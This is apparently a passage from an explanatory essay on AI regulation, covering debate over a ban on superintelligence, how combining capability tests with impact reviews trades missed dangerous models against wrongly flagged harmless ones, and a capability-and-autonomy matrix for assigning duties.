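Opponents argue that China would continue while the US stopped. Sanders replies that Ronald Reagan negotiated nuclear limits with the Soviet Union. Scher and colleagues accept that a national ban wouldn't last. They estimate that if only the US paused, a Chinese company might catch up in about six months. Their proposal therefore depends on an agreement between the two governments, with inspectors tracking chips. They acknowledge that the political will for this doesn't yet exist.

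A ban would also delay the benefits of more advanced AI. Aguirre thinks controllable tools could provide most of them, but admits that some cures would take longer. He still argues that waiting is better, because people can build superintelligence later but may be unable to undo a disaster. The strength of this argument depends on the length of the wait as well as the size of the risk. Scher and colleagues envisage a halt that might last decades, and many people who are now ill wouldn't live to benefit from later advances.

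Stuart Russell, an AI researcher who signed the statement, describes it as a demand for adequate safety measures rather than a ban "in the usual sense". That description is fair if the ban can realistically end. The statement doesn't specify what share of scientists would make a consensus or how anyone would measure public support, so a law based on it would need to define the conditions for lifting the ban as well as for imposing it.

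### Combining scales

Using two scales together can correct some of the faults of each, but the result depends on whether a model must be flagged by both tests or only one. Suppose a capability test identifies 90% of dangerous models, an impact review identifies 80%, each wrongly flags 10% of harmless models, and their mistakes are independent. If one flag is enough, the two tests together identify 98% of dangerous models and wrongly flag 19% of harmless ones. If both flags are required, they identify 72% of dangerous models and wrongly flag 1% of harmless ones.

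| Rule | Dangerous models covered | Harmless models covered |
|---|---|---|
| A model must meet both tests | 72% | 1% |
| Either test is enough | 98% | 19% |

A capability trigger followed by an impact review works like the first row if the review can release a model from its duties. This arrangement suits burdensome duties, such as a long delay before release. The second row suits light duties, such as registration, where including a harmless model does little damage. In practice, the testers' and reviewers' mistakes won't be fully independent, because a company that hides evidence from the testers will probably hide it from the reviewers too.

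Schuett favours definitions that combine several elements and gives the example of facial recognition that is trained by supervised learning (from labelled examples) and used for law enforcement. Each added condition narrows the rule but also gives companies another way to avoid it. A supplier could switch to a different training method and sell the police much the same product.

A matrix of capability and autonomy works better for a model with many uses. The developer could be responsible for the capability rating, which it knows best, and each business that deploys the model could be responsible for the autonomy rating, which depends on the settings that business chooses. A business that turned off human approval would then take on new duties without the developer having to do anything.

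The burden is mainly administrative. With five levels of each property, legislators would have to set requirements for 25 combinations. Thousands of small businesses would have to rate their own software, and many would get it wrong or choose the rating with the fewest duties. A government could reduce this work by requiring autonomy ratings only for models that have crossed a risk threshold, but it would miss weak agents that cause harm because so many businesses leave them unsupervised.
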